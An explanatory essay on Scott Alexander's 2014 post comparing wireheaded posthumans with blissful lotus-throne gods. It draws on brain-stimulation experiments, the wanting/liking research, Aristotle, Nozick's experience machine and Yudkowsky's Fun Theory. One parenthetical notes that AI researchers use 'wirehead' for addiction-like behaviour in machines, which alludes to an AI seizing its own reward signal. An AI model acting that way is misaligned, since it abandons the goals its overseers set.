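# Scott Alexander's "Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones": is a future of motionless bliss good?

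## The essay and the question it asks

"Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones" is a short essay about the far future, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 28 January 2014. It describes two possible futures for humanity's remote descendants. In one, they sit in dingy rooms with the reward circuits of their brains permanently on. In the other, they sit on lotus thrones as all-knowing, blissful Buddhas. Alexander despises the first future and accepts the second, but finds that he can't easily say what separates them. "Scott Alexander" is the pseudonym of a Bay Area psychiatrist who began writing the blog in 2013 (Lewis-Kraus, 2020). The full text is in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*, an online selection of his posts.

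### Wireheading and hedonism

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain's reward system, instead of through activities or events. A good meal also activates the reward system, but wireheading does so without the food. The tool could be an electrode, a drug, or an edit to the software of a mind that runs on a computer. The choice doesn't matter much, and Alexander switches freely among all three.

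The wireheading entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, starts with electrical stimulation, then broadens the term to include any method that produces "counterfeit utility" by maximizing a good feeling while failing to realize what we value. This broader sense doesn't help with Alexander's question, because calling the pleasure counterfeit already assumes that something is wrong with it.

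Readers usually credit the word to the science-fiction writer Larry Niven. They have in mind a story published in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", and later as "Death by Ecstasy". In it, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and still grinning, with an implant in his skull that had stimulated the pleasure centers of his brain. The novelist Spider Robinson, in 1981 acknowledgements on the publisher Baen's website, called the story "probably the definitive story on the subject".

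Whether the actual word is in it is less clear. In the opening scene, which is available as an extract in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*, Niven writes of "a current addict" and calls the device a droud. In a forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one reader reported browsing the whole story without spotting "wirehead" and then finding it in another Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. Another put the first use in William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch*, from 1959, but nobody in the thread produced a page number. So the idea was in Niven's fiction by 1969 and the word, apparently, by 1973. (Some AI researchers now use the same word for something like addiction in machines, according to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*. Alexander means minds descended from ours.)

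The other term is hedonism, which in philosophy is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. A hedonist can value knowledge or friendship, but only for the pleasure they bring or the suffering they prevent. Alexander never uses the term in the essay, but it matters to his comparison because for a hedonist, two futures with the same amount of pleasure and no suffering are equally good, whatever else they contain. Someone who thinks knowledge or achievement is good apart from any pleasure in it would also have to compare how much of those goods each future contains before calling the two equal.

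### A world with nothing left to do

Alexander starts from what he calls technological omnipotence. Our posthuman descendants, whose minds and powers far exceed ours, can do anything they like so easily that every activity becomes "boring and meaningless". He explains separately why this happens to each of four pursuits.

Wealth is pointless once a nanofactory, or a quick edit to a virtual world, can give anyone a mansion the size of a planet. People might still compete for computing resources, but they would all be smart enough to play perfectly, so whoever moved first would stay ahead permanently. The gaps would widen in fractions of a second until competition became impossible.

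Sport could become a contest over who can type the bigger number into the variable that sets athletic ability. Alexander imagines the World Anti-Doping Agency preventing this by making everyone compete in their original human bodies. Even then, players and spectators could all simulate the match in their heads, molecule by molecule, long before it took place, so playing it would be a formality.

Art loses its interest because a viewer can infer the painter's exact state of mind from a painting. No one learns from it either, since everyone's concepts are already in the best possible order and minds differ only in computing power.

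As for science, either somebody discovered everything long ago, or the remaining discoveries require only the brute force of running the best-known Bayesian algorithm (a procedure for revising beliefs in the light of evidence) until it produces an answer. Finding a better algorithm also takes only brute force, because there is a best-known algorithm for doing that.

Two different losses are at work in these cases. Mansions and muscles become dull because they cost nothing, whereas the match, the painting and the experiment become dull because everyone can work out in advance what is in them. Neither loss obviously spoils love or friendship, which Alexander leaves out, so he gets from four pursuits to "every activity" rather quickly. For the puzzle at the end of the essay this isn't a serious gap. The boredom is there to explain why posthumans would take up wireheading in the first place,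 and a reader who thinks they would find plenty to do can still compare the two pictures that follow. (Alexander came back to the boredom of a solved world years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

Alexander thinks life sounds "pretty boring" even in the kindest version of this world, where the dominant minds want everyone else to be as happy as possible. He sees two ways for posthumans to cope.

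One option is for the posthumans to limit themselves. They could decline to use their full intelligence, which would bring back uncertainty and choice. They could take on human brains and bodies and live among others who had done the same, at the level that best suits their values. But a being who can end any pain at will is likely to do so at the first minor injury. So some of them might deliberately forget what they are and live ordinary lives, convinced that they are human. Alexander adds in brackets that he gives "moderate probability" to this having already happened, in which case some or all of us would be posthumans who have forgotten it.

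The other way is for posthumans who don't want to play games to delete their capacity for boredom, along with their desires for art and science, and set their brains to be deliriously happy no matter what happens. Then they sit around enjoying it. Alexander explains that futurists call this wireheading, after the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own reward systems until they died. He also quotes a case report on a pain patient who came to use her implant almost as compulsively.

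Alexander admits that it is unclear whether such wires make people happy or merely instill a compulsion, and guesses that they do some of both. Then he sets the doubt aside: "drug use is messy, and wireheading is perfect." The essay therefore assumes that the wireheads are as happy as they look. Without that assumption, wireheading might simply fail to produce happiness, and the essay's puzzle would not arise.

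### Dingy rooms and lotus thrones

Alexander writes that most people think of wireheading as an ignoble end for the human race. As he describes it, our descendants sit in dingy rooms taking endless hits of "some ultra-super-drug", and all their knowledge and power go unused except for the tiny fraction that keeps the drug coming and pumps nutrients into their veins. He concedes that this is probably better than a desperate search for something more interesting than setting your athletic ability to an absurdly large number and playing sports. But he finds it hard not to feel contempt for beings who choose "such a pathetic existence".

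Niven had already used the squalid room in 1969. His dead man sat in a windowless apartment with almost nothing of his own in it, and Niven spends most of the scene on the apartment before he gets to the cord running from the man's head to the wall socket. Niven's addict starved, which is an excellent reason to find the scene horrible. Alexander's wireheads have a steady supply of nutrients and are in no danger, but they are still placed in a squalid room and regarded with contempt.

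Then Alexander changes the picture. Imagine the same descendants as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones (the lotus is the traditional seat of a Buddha in Buddhist art), in a state of blissful tranquility. On his description, they have:

- Awareness of everything that goes on in the universe, and of why it happens. The wireheads' knowledge, by contrast, goes to waste.
- Equanimity. Whether a sparrow falls or a galaxy burns itself up, they respond with acceptance. Alexander tells us nothing about how the wireheads respond to events, and presumably they don't notice any.
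- Boundless joy, which they feel as they reflect on their own perfection, omnipotence and omniscience. The wireheads' pleasure isn't about anything.
- No remaining duty beyond sitting and reflecting, because suffering and death are long gone. Alexander doesn't say whether anyone is suffering outside the wireheads' rooms.

The list of differences doesn't include power. The lotus gods are omnipotent and pleased about it, but they do no more with their omnipotence than the wireheads do with theirs.

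"I am pretty okay with this future," Alexander writes, and his reaction surprises him. He thinks he has only replaced the dingy room with a throne and changed his metaphor for the feelings from "drug-addled pleasure" to "cosmic bliss", which seems to him "more like a change in decoration than a change in substance". He ends the essay by asking, without answering, whether he should worry that a simple change in decoration can turn a heavily dystopian future into a heavily utopian one.

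Alexander used the thrones again in "Answer to Job", a comic story from March 2015 that was also included in Slate Star Codex Abridged. In it, God tells Job that the most perfectly happy and just universe has no space, time or bodies, and that its inhabitants sit on lotus thrones and contemplate the perfection of all things. Nobody in the story finds this contemptible, and Job says he would rather live there than in his own universe. The story suggests that lotus thrones were still Alexander's default picture of a perfect world fourteen months after the essay, though a joke about theodicy is weak evidence of his considered verdict on such a world.

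### Four claims that cannot all be true

Alexander's puzzle comes out more sharply as a set of four claims:

1. The wirehead future is bad.
2. The lotus-god future is good.
3. The two futures differ only in decoration.
4. Decoration cannot turn a bad future into a good one.

Each claim is plausible alone, and any three are consistent, but all four together are not. If one future is bad, the other is good, and they differ only in decoration, then decoration makes the difference between bad and good, which the last claim rules out. Alexander's wording is looser, since he feels contempt for one future, is "pretty okay" with the other, and says the change "seems" decorative. But his closing talk of heavily dystopian and heavily utopian futures is strong enough to justify the stricter version.

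Anyone who wants to get out of the contradiction has to give something up, and each way out comes with something to explain.

Someone who thinks the two futures differ in more than decoration would naturally start with the list of what the lotus gods have, since it includes more than a throne and a metaphor. But any difference they find must be big enough to move a future from one end of the scale to the other.

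One might instead hold that both futures lack something, and give up the claim that the lotus-god future is good. On this view, Alexander's contempt was justified, and he was wrong to let the image of the thrones change his mind. Anyone who takes this view must explain why the lotus-god future appealed to him at all, and what exactly is missing from the life of a being who knows everything, feels boundless joy and has left no duty undone.

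A hedonist will instead want to give up the claim that the wirehead future is bad and say that both futures are good, treating the contempt as a reaction to the grubby room. This is the simplest answer but probably the hardest to accept, since the hedonist must then welcome the dingy rooms. It also leads to the idea of filling the future with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources used, though Alexander doesn't mention it.

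Someone could instead reject the remaining principle, the one about decoration, by saying that beauty counts for its own sake, so that a universe full of thrones is better than a universe full of squalid rooms. Perhaps it is a little better, but beauty would have to matter a great deal to turn a dystopia into a utopia. Also, half of what Alexander counts as decoration is only in his description of the future. He chose the phrases "drug-addled pleasure" and "cosmic bliss" in 2014 for what may be the same feeling, and his choice of phrase doesn't make the beings who have that feeling any better off. A bolder way to reject the principle is to say that a future is good just insofar as it strikes us as good. That removes the contradiction, but it implies that anyone could improve the far future by rewriting a paragraph about it.

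Alexander's literal question, whether he should worry about how easily his verdict flipped, is narrower than the puzzle. One can answer yes without knowing which of the four claims is false. The flip is a reason to distrust quick reactions to descriptions of the far future, including his own, but it doesn't show which reaction, if either, was wrong. The contempt may be the mistake, or the approval, or both may be sound responses to a difference he felt but failed to name.

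## The case that lotus gods differ from wireheads

Anyone who wants to keep both of Alexander's reactions has to find a difference between the two futures that is more than decorative. His own examples suggest one. He introduced wireheading through rats that pressed a lever for electric current and a pain patient who kept turning up her implant, all of whom found it hard to stop. People don't imagine a Buddha struggling to stop. So perhaps wireheads are compulsive while lotus gods are at peace, in which case the two futures contain different states of mind.

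### The rats and the patient

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. He was aiming an electrode at a part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but missed. According to Olds's account, reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), the rat got a mild shock to the brain whenever it visited one corner of a box, and it kept going back.

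Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, let rats shock their own brains by pressing a lever. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, 15 rats had electrodes in nine different brain areas. The lever delivered current for three hours a day and did nothing for another half hour, and the experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which each rat pressed it. How often the rats pressed depended on where the tip of the electrode was. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed the lever in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. A rat with its electrode in the caudate pressed it in 4% of intervals either way, and three other rats pressed it only when the current was off.

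Alexander writes that the rats pressed the lever rather than eat or sleep, and that "they eventually died". The rats of 1954 died because the experimenters killed them to examine their brains. Outside the box they ate normally. Rats in these experiments also slept. When Olds turned off the current on the first rat to use the lever, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds 1958) describes a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Another rat, with a septal electrode, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day. Given the lever for 24 hours, it pressed only 1,000 times in total, apparently because it had had enough.

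The starvation story has a basis in later experiments. In Olds's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, hungry rats with 45 minutes a day to eat gave up food almost entirely when another pedal offered brain stimulation, and "would have died of starvation" if the experimenter hadn't stepped in. But in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978), only half of the 16 thirsty or hungry rats given the same kind of choice neglected both water and food. The other eight kept pressing for both. Seven of the eight self-deprivers had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibers central to the reward system, and none of the other eight did.

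Rossi and Stutz also recorded each rat's presses for current on tape. Later they played the same pattern of current back into its brain while only the food or water lever worked, and the rats ate and drank about as much as they did without it. So the current hadn't abolished hunger or thirst. The rats starved themselves only when they had to work for the current and could have been working for food instead. More recently, the experimenters in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* stimulated the medial forebrain bundle continuously for up to six weeks. Their rats lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks, and then gained weight. (The paper presents this as refuting the old idea that such stimulation trumps the need to eat, which goes too far, because these rats got the current whatever they did and never had to choose.)

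This matters for the essay because Alexander's wireheads may not be pressing anything. They reprogram their brains to be happy "no matter what", which makes them more like the rats with the tape than the rats with the lever. They start taking "hits" only when he describes the dingy rooms.

Alexander says the same pattern occurred in "chronic pain patients", but the passage he quotes is about a single patient. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensations from the body. The rats' best electrode sites were elsewhere in the brain. She may also have been unusually vulnerable, since the blog post *woman addicted to brain implant* (2009) mentions a history of heavy addiction to opioid painkillers and alcohol.

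Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes more of the case report than Alexander does. Soon after the operation, the patient noticed that the current produced erotic sensations. She heightened them by running the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and adding short bursts at full power, though she never reached orgasm. Alexander's quotation begins just after this, so it includes the ulcer on her finger and her neglected family but omits the pleasure.

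She clearly felt some pleasure, but the rest of the report is grim. While the current ran, the left side of her body weakened and lost sensation, and her stress hormones rose. Over two years she developed attacks of anxiety, a sense of detachment from herself, and almost complete inactivity. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. If this is what wireheading is like, it seems to call for pity rather than contempt.

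### Wanting without liking

Compulsion can separate the two futures only if someone can be driven toward something without enjoying it much. Olds considered a cruder version of this worry, that his rats pressed the pedal only through "some sort of compulsion in a small, confined box", so he made them run a maze for the current. Their average time on the first run of the day, long after their last brain stimulation, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds by the fourth. Other rats crossed a painfully electrified grid to reach the next lever.

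That is good evidence that the rats wanted the current, but it doesn't show whether they liked it. Olds describes brain sites, discovered by Warren Roberts, where a confined rat would press rapidly for stimulation but flee the box if it could find a way out.

Alexander had made this point four years before the essay, in a 2010 post, *Are wireheads happy?*. He borrows a distinction from neuroscience between wanting something, which is being driven to get it, and liking it, which is enjoying it. Eating one Pringle makes him want the next far more, though the next tastes no better. He loved every second of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down to it. He warns that a wirehead might find a black-market brain surgeon and end up desperate to keep the current running without being happy at all.

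Alexander's evidence is a University of Michigan study of rats, which he doesn't name. The distinction between wanting and liking is mostly the work of Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist there. Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge watches their faces. Like human babies, they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. He measures wanting separately, by how much they eat or how hard they work for food. When Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube, but they still licked their lips at sugar, so they still liked it even though they no longer wanted it.

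The opposite result is closer to wireheading. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to stimulate rats' lateral hypothalamus, one of the most reliable regions for self-stimulation in Olds's mapping. The current made the rats eat eagerly, but they didn't lick their lips any more at sugar, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. In a 2020 study from Berridge's laboratory, *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala with a laser whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave painful shocks, and rats kept coming back to touch the rod. Only 7 of the 29 rats in the study would work for the laser by itself.

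The post's summary of the neuroscience, that dopamine drives wanting and opioids drive liking, is still broadly right. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, from 2022, supports the dopamine half, describing a consensus that dopamine neurons play a crucial role in self-stimulation. The opioid half is too simple. In their 2015 review *Pleasure Systems in the Brain*, Berridge and Morten Kringelbach locate liking in small "hotspots", where opioids and some other chemicals intensify it. Outside the hotspots, opioids can make a rat eat more without enjoying the food more.

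A rat at the lever may still feel something good. Lip-licking measures how much a rat likes sugar, and the current might feel wonderful without making anything taste better. The pain patient did report pleasure. But *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Frantic pressing is therefore poor evidence of bliss, though it is the main reason wireheading looks blissful.

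### Bliss without much pull

The lotus gods need the reverse, great enjoyment with no craving. The nearest thing anyone reports is jhana, a state of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation. Alexander has written about it several times on his later blog. In 2022 he discussed Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher who describes jhana as enormously pleasurable but feels so little pull toward it that he forgets it is available. If Cammarata is right about his own experience, then "drug-addled pleasure" and "cosmic bliss" could describe two different conditions, and Alexander may have changed which one he was discussing when he switched phrases.

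The obvious objection is that nobody can check Cammarata's account. He might be exaggerating, or remembering a calm state as an ecstatic one. Brain imaging helps only a little. Michael Hagerty and colleagues scanned one experienced meditator for a 2013 case study and found activity during jhana in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. But they scanned only one person, and the nucleus accumbens is involved in both wanting and liking, so the scan can't show which was occurring. Jhana's lack of pull should be easier to test than its bliss. Researchers could record how often people who can enter jhana at will do so, and how they react when they can't.

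*In What Sense Is Life Suffering?*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, relays an account of nirvana that would further widen the difference between lotus gods and wireheads. He credits it to a writer called lsusr, who compares valence, how good or bad an experience feels, to temperature. Physically there is only heat, and even an Alaskan winter night has plenty of it, though people think of hot and cold as two things with a neutral point between them. Likewise, on this account, there is only suffering. Joy is the feeling of having less suffering than usual, and nirvana is like absolute zero, with none left. Nirvana is also permanent, unlike jhana, and better from moment to moment.

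On this scale a person on heroin is still some way above zero, and presumably so is a wirehead. The lotus gods would then simply feel better. The model is elegant, but the evidence for it is mostly that it fits what meditators say. It also fits the essay's lotus gods less well than it first seems to, because Alexander gives them boundless joy at their own perfection, while the meditators he describes in 2025 regard happiness as an obstacle to nirvana.

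Buddhist scripture also gives reasons to be wary of bliss as a final destination. The gods in its heavens live long, happy lives, but they eventually die and are reborn elsewhere. In one discourse of the Pali canon, the disciple Sariputta teaches a dying brahmin how to reach the heaven of Brahma. After the brahmin is reborn there, the Buddha asks Sariputta why he led him only to that inferior world when there was more to be done. The brahmin had not attained liberation, which requires insight into how things are. A Buddhist could therefore approve of the figures on the thrones, if they really are Buddhas, while seeing a roomful of wireheads as at best another heaven.

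### Knowledge in use

Knowledge is the other major thing Alexander says the lotus gods have. The wireheads also have it, but they don't use it.

Aristotle thought happiness required activity. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he points out that a person could possess virtue while asleep, or while doing nothing for a whole lifetime, and that nobody would call such a life happy. In Book X, chapter 8, he asks what the gods do. He thinks it would be ridiculous for them to make contracts and return deposits, or to face dangers bravely. They have nobody to be generous to and no bad appetites to restrain. Yet everyone assumes that they are alive and active, and don't sleep like Endymion, who slept forever in Greek myth. Without practical action or production, only contemplation is left, so Aristotle concludes that this is what the gods do and that it is the happiest activity.

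Aristotle's argument starts from nearly the same place as Alexander's, with beings so powerful that ordinary pursuits make no sense for them, but it gives a reason to deny that the two futures are equally idle. A lotus god sits still but is exercising its mind on everything in the universe, while a wirehead is like Endymion, the sleeper of Greek myth who never wakes, with pleasant dreams added. Aristotle also would not worry that the lotus gods have nothing left to discover, since he says that people who know pass their time more pleasantly than those still inquiring.

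Aristotle would also deny that the bliss is the same in both futures, because he held that a pleasure completes an activity and that pleasures differ in kind when the activities do. On this view, the joy of understanding a galaxy's death is a different pleasure from the buzz of a stimulated circuit, even if the two are equally intense. A hedonist who counts only how good an experience feels can reply that Aristotle has described two sources of the same good.

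### Changing one wirehead at a time

Turning a wirehead into a lotus god in stages helps show which of these differences matters. The first stage is a being in a dingy room that presses a lever all day, as the pain patient did with her dial, and gets very little enjoyment from it.

1. Change the setting. The being now sits on a vast lotus throne and is still pressing the lever. This is hardly an improvement, and the throne might even make the scene more disturbing.
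2. Replace craving with enjoyment. The lever goes, and the being feels wonderful all the time. Here the verdict changes a great deal. A life that was bad for the one living it has become pleasant, and what remains to object to is that it seems like a waste.
3. Add the freedom to stop. The being can get up whenever it likes, and occasionally does, much as Cammarata can take or leave jhana. It now looks less like an addict and more like someone taking a very long bath. Contempt is harder to justify, though a future made up entirely of baths is still nobody's idea of the height of civilization.
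4. Add knowledge in use. The being understands everything that happens and why, and its joy is about what it understands. It has become a lotus god, and many people who merely tolerated it at the previous stage will now find something to admire.

The order in which the features are added affects the result. If the being gains knowledge before enjoyment, it understands the whole universe, including that it is wasting eternity on a lever it doesn't enjoy, which sounds worse than not knowing. So the features don't each add a fixed amount of value. Changing the setting, however, makes very little difference at any stage, which fits the principle that decoration can't turn a bad future into a good one.

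The largest shift comes with enjoyment, which is a problem for this line of argument because Alexander's wireheads already have it. He stipulated that wireheading is "perfect". A posthuman engineer who had read Berridge would leave the craving circuits alone and stimulate only the hotspots for liking. Alexander anticipated this in 2010, when he quoted a description of opioid stimulation as producing "emotionally self-sufficient bliss" and remarked that going too far toward liking risks something that differs from wireheading only in where the probe goes. In his later review of *Deep Utopia* on Astral Codex Ten, he assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilization "will know how to wirehead people safely". The rats and the patient are evidence of the dangers of crude wireheading, but little evidence about the kind in the essay.

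If a wirehead doesn't crave its bliss, it can differ from a lotus god only in freedom and knowledge, and freedom turns out to depend on knowledge. Such a wirehead can have an off switch, but it has also deleted its boredom and its desires for art and science, so it's hard to see what would ever lead it to use the switch. The same might be true of a lotus god, which accepts everything with equanimity. But the lotus god sees what it is passing up and would notice if anyone needed its help, while the wirehead stays in its room without looking at the alternatives.

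The remaining possible difference is that the lotus gods are using their knowledge. A fair test is to replace the throne with a dingy room and a feeding tube, while the being in it still understands the entire universe and rejoices in it. If someone still approves of this being, the difference is more than decoration. But it may be too small to justify Alexander's two verdicts. Once the wireheads really are happy and free to leave, their future looks more like a harmless waste than a dystopia, so this defense of the lotus gods also weakens the case against the wireheads.

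## The case that both futures lack something

If lotus gods are only a little better off than contented wireheads, perhaps we should think less of the lotus gods. On this view, Alexander was right to despise the future of wireheads in dingy rooms, and he should have kept some of that contempt for the future of gods on lotus thrones, because both lack something important. The obvious candidate is activity, since nobody in either future does anything.

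### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard argument that a life can be full of pleasure and still lack something. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. They might feel that they are writing a great poem or falling in love, and they don't remember plugging in. Nozick thought we have three reasons to stay out of the machine, though we would have none if pleasure were all that mattered to us and the machine offered more of it than ordinary life does.

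We want to do certain things, he says, and not just have the experience of doing them. This counts against both of Alexander's futures. In fact it counts against them more heavily than against the machine, since a person in the tank at least seems to be writing a poem, while wireheads and lotus gods don't even seem to. (Aristotle would say that a lotus god is doing something, namely contemplating, but its contemplation leaves everything as it was.)

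We also want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick calls someone floating in a tank "an indeterminate blob", who is neither brave nor kind nor witty. This description fits the wireheads well but the lotus gods only in part. A lotus god is wise and calm, but it can't be brave or kind, because Alexander's future contains no danger and no one who needs kindness.

Finally, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, and cuts us off from anything deeper. This objection counts only against the wireheads, and even they, unlike the person in the tank, aren't deceived about the world but just ignore it. The lotus gods are in closer contact with reality than anyone has ever been. So someone who wants to reject the lotus gods can't rely on the usual lesson of the experience machine, that reality matters as well as pleasure, and needs Nozick's point about doing things instead.

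### Would people really refuse?

Nozick expected most people to stay out of the machine, and most people say they would. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the 1974 version to people, 84% were against plugging in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. So were 71% of the people who read a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77% of professional philosophers said they wouldn't enter the machine and 13% said they would.

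A majority can't make something valuable by preferring it. Most of us care about money, but that doesn't make money good in itself. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about things besides their own experiences because those things are worth caring about. But then a better explanation of the refusals would undermine the argument.

Felipe De Brigard tested one in 2010 by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to unplug. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, and varied what he told them about their real lives. Of those told nothing, 54% wanted to leave the machine, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco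 and 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison.

De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever we already have, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he also blames risk aversion. Status quo bias would explain why about half the students chose to stay in a machine that, on Nozick's view, they had good reason to leave. It would also explain why no more of them chose to leave for a fortune in Monaco than for a life they knew nothing about. It doesn't explain why the other half wanted to leave. The effect may also not be a bias. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's rival explanation that people want to keep their existing relationships, which seems a perfectly rational reason to stay. The sample was also tiny. If De Brigard divided his students evenly, the 13% who preferred a real prison were three people.

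Weijers tested how much of the original refusal came from status quo bias. He rewrote the story so that neither life was the familiar one, asked people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and removed irrelevant worries. In his original test, a third of those who refused had ignored part of the setup, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Together, these changes cut refusals by 40 percentage points, to less than half. Only 12 of those points came from removing the effect of the status quo. So the intuition is much weaker than the first surveys suggested, but status quo bias isn't the main reason.

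None of this applies neatly to Alexander's question, because he asks what we think of our descendants' lives, and a posthuman who has always sat on a throne has no old friends to abandon. Kelly Inglis came closer in 2021 with a survey about a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure without a simulated world. This is more or less the wirehead future, and only 5.3% of respondents thought it would be a good one to achieve, so most people seem to share Alexander's low opinion of wireheads. But someone who rejects Inglis's machine could still approve of lotus gods, who have much besides pure pleasure.

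### Effort and boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the forum LessWrong, has written at length about what a good future needs besides pleasure. He was already asking in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) whether "blissing out" your pleasure center is the highest form of existence.

In 2007 Yudkowsky recalled meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. He values the joy and the discovery, and he thinks that full value requires both. He also sees no value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures nobody ever sees.

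The lotus gods pass this test because the knowledge they rejoice in is real. But they have nothing left to find out or attempt. Yudkowsky made this the subject of *Fun Theory*, a series of posts he began in December 2008.

In *High Challenge* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a future where machines do all the work and people play computer games. But games take effort, so somebody writes a program to help with the hard parts. Then somebody asks why the games weren't easier to begin with, and the players end up "just staring at a screen that says 'YOU WIN', forever". The gods on lotus thrones seem to be in a similar position, since they feel the reward without doing anything.

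Yudkowsky argues that a goal can be good to reach without being good to live for. Someone who has worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer and gets the chance to buy one from an alien for thirty dollars should "shut up and take it". But once people have cured cancer, they have nothing left to do toward that goal. In the long run, he wants us to value whole histories, including the effort that goes into them, whereas the lotus gods have only an excellent end state.

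He then considers whether a good history could consist of passive experience, "like the Buddhist Heaven". He isn't sure how anyone would build a purely passive mind, since even idle thoughts in bed use brain areas that evolved to solve problems. But his main answer is that he wouldn't want such a mind: "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." This is honest, but it won't persuade someone who feels pretty okay about the lotus gods.

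His argument about boredom is better. In January 2009 he argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future could have almost everything we care about and still be worthless because it lacked one thing. Suppose a mind had nearly all human values except our dislike of repetition. It might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Even if the experience were wonderful, that seems a terrible waste of a universe.

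The wireheads, who have deleted their boredom, do something close to this. It is less clear whether the lotus gods do. Something new is always happening in the universe they watch, but they respond to all of it with the same equanimity.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people care about novelty as much as Yudkowsky does. He argued that many are happy to keep winning the same way every year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for the status. Yudkowsky replied that even these people don't eat the same food every day or watch the same movie every time they go to the theater.

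Yudkowsky's own exceptions to boredom may cause him more trouble. He thinks it's fine never to get bored with breathing or thinking, though both are endlessly repetitive. He describes a nightmare in which a sentient chess program, which has always found each game fresh, gains access to its own code and sees that it has been running the same few steps every time. To avoid this, he says, a mind that can edit itself could reasonably exempt its own basic workings from boredom. But a lotus god could claim the same exemption for contemplation. Yudkowsky's rule is to seek novelty at the level between basic machinery and basic values, and it isn't obvious whether an eternity of understanding everything belongs at that level.

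### What is left when everything is finished

Alexander's challenge to all of this is that posthumans have already finished with sport, art and science, so suggesting that they take up such activities would not help.

Yudkowsky doubts that they would ever finish. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he responds to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which an immortal called Peer has mastered mathematics, written over three hundred comic operas and grasped the nature of consciousness. Peer now carves table legs. He has made 162,329, and has modified himself to find the work deeply satisfying. Yudkowsky finds the passage "utterly horrifying", and thinks Egan has underestimated how much there is to do.

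He argues that learning uses up fun, since nobody can have the same insight twice, but also brings harder problems within reach. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size. Only a few are fun, meaning hard enough to be worth the trouble and easy enough to learn from. But even if the number of fun problems grew only as the square of the mind's size (an illustrative rate, not a measured one), he thinks each level would offer more fun than anyone could get through before moving up to the next.

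Yudkowsky also appeals to the Busy Beaver problem in computer science, which is to find the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops. No single program can solve this for every size, and he takes that as a hint, though he admits not a conclusive one, that the supply of deep insights is endless. One reader objected that solving the umpteenth irrelevant mathematical problem is no better than making the umpteenth table leg. That seems right, unless the problem teaches something that matters elsewhere, and Alexander's posthumans would presumably leave it to the best algorithm they know anyway.

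In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that everything important has been done and asks what people could still do. Alexander explains in his Astral Codex Ten review that people could always fall back on safe wireheading. But some would regard that as cheating, so Bostrom offers a series of answers for people with progressively stricter definitions of cheating.

Someone who merely wants to avoid wireheading could spend eternity appreciating art, or the elegance of scientific truths that others discovered long ago. If the great art ran out, people could adjust their sense of what is interesting and enjoy finer distinctions. Yudkowsky would probably object, since he says that changing the color of the pixels doesn't make a video game new. Bostrom suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as the one you had a century earlier. Alexander adds that nobody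 accuses a British aristocrat of wireheading for spending his days with a newspaper, a dog and a Jane Austen novel. But lotus gods already appreciate everything there is, so anyone who would settle for appreciation has no reason to object to their lives.

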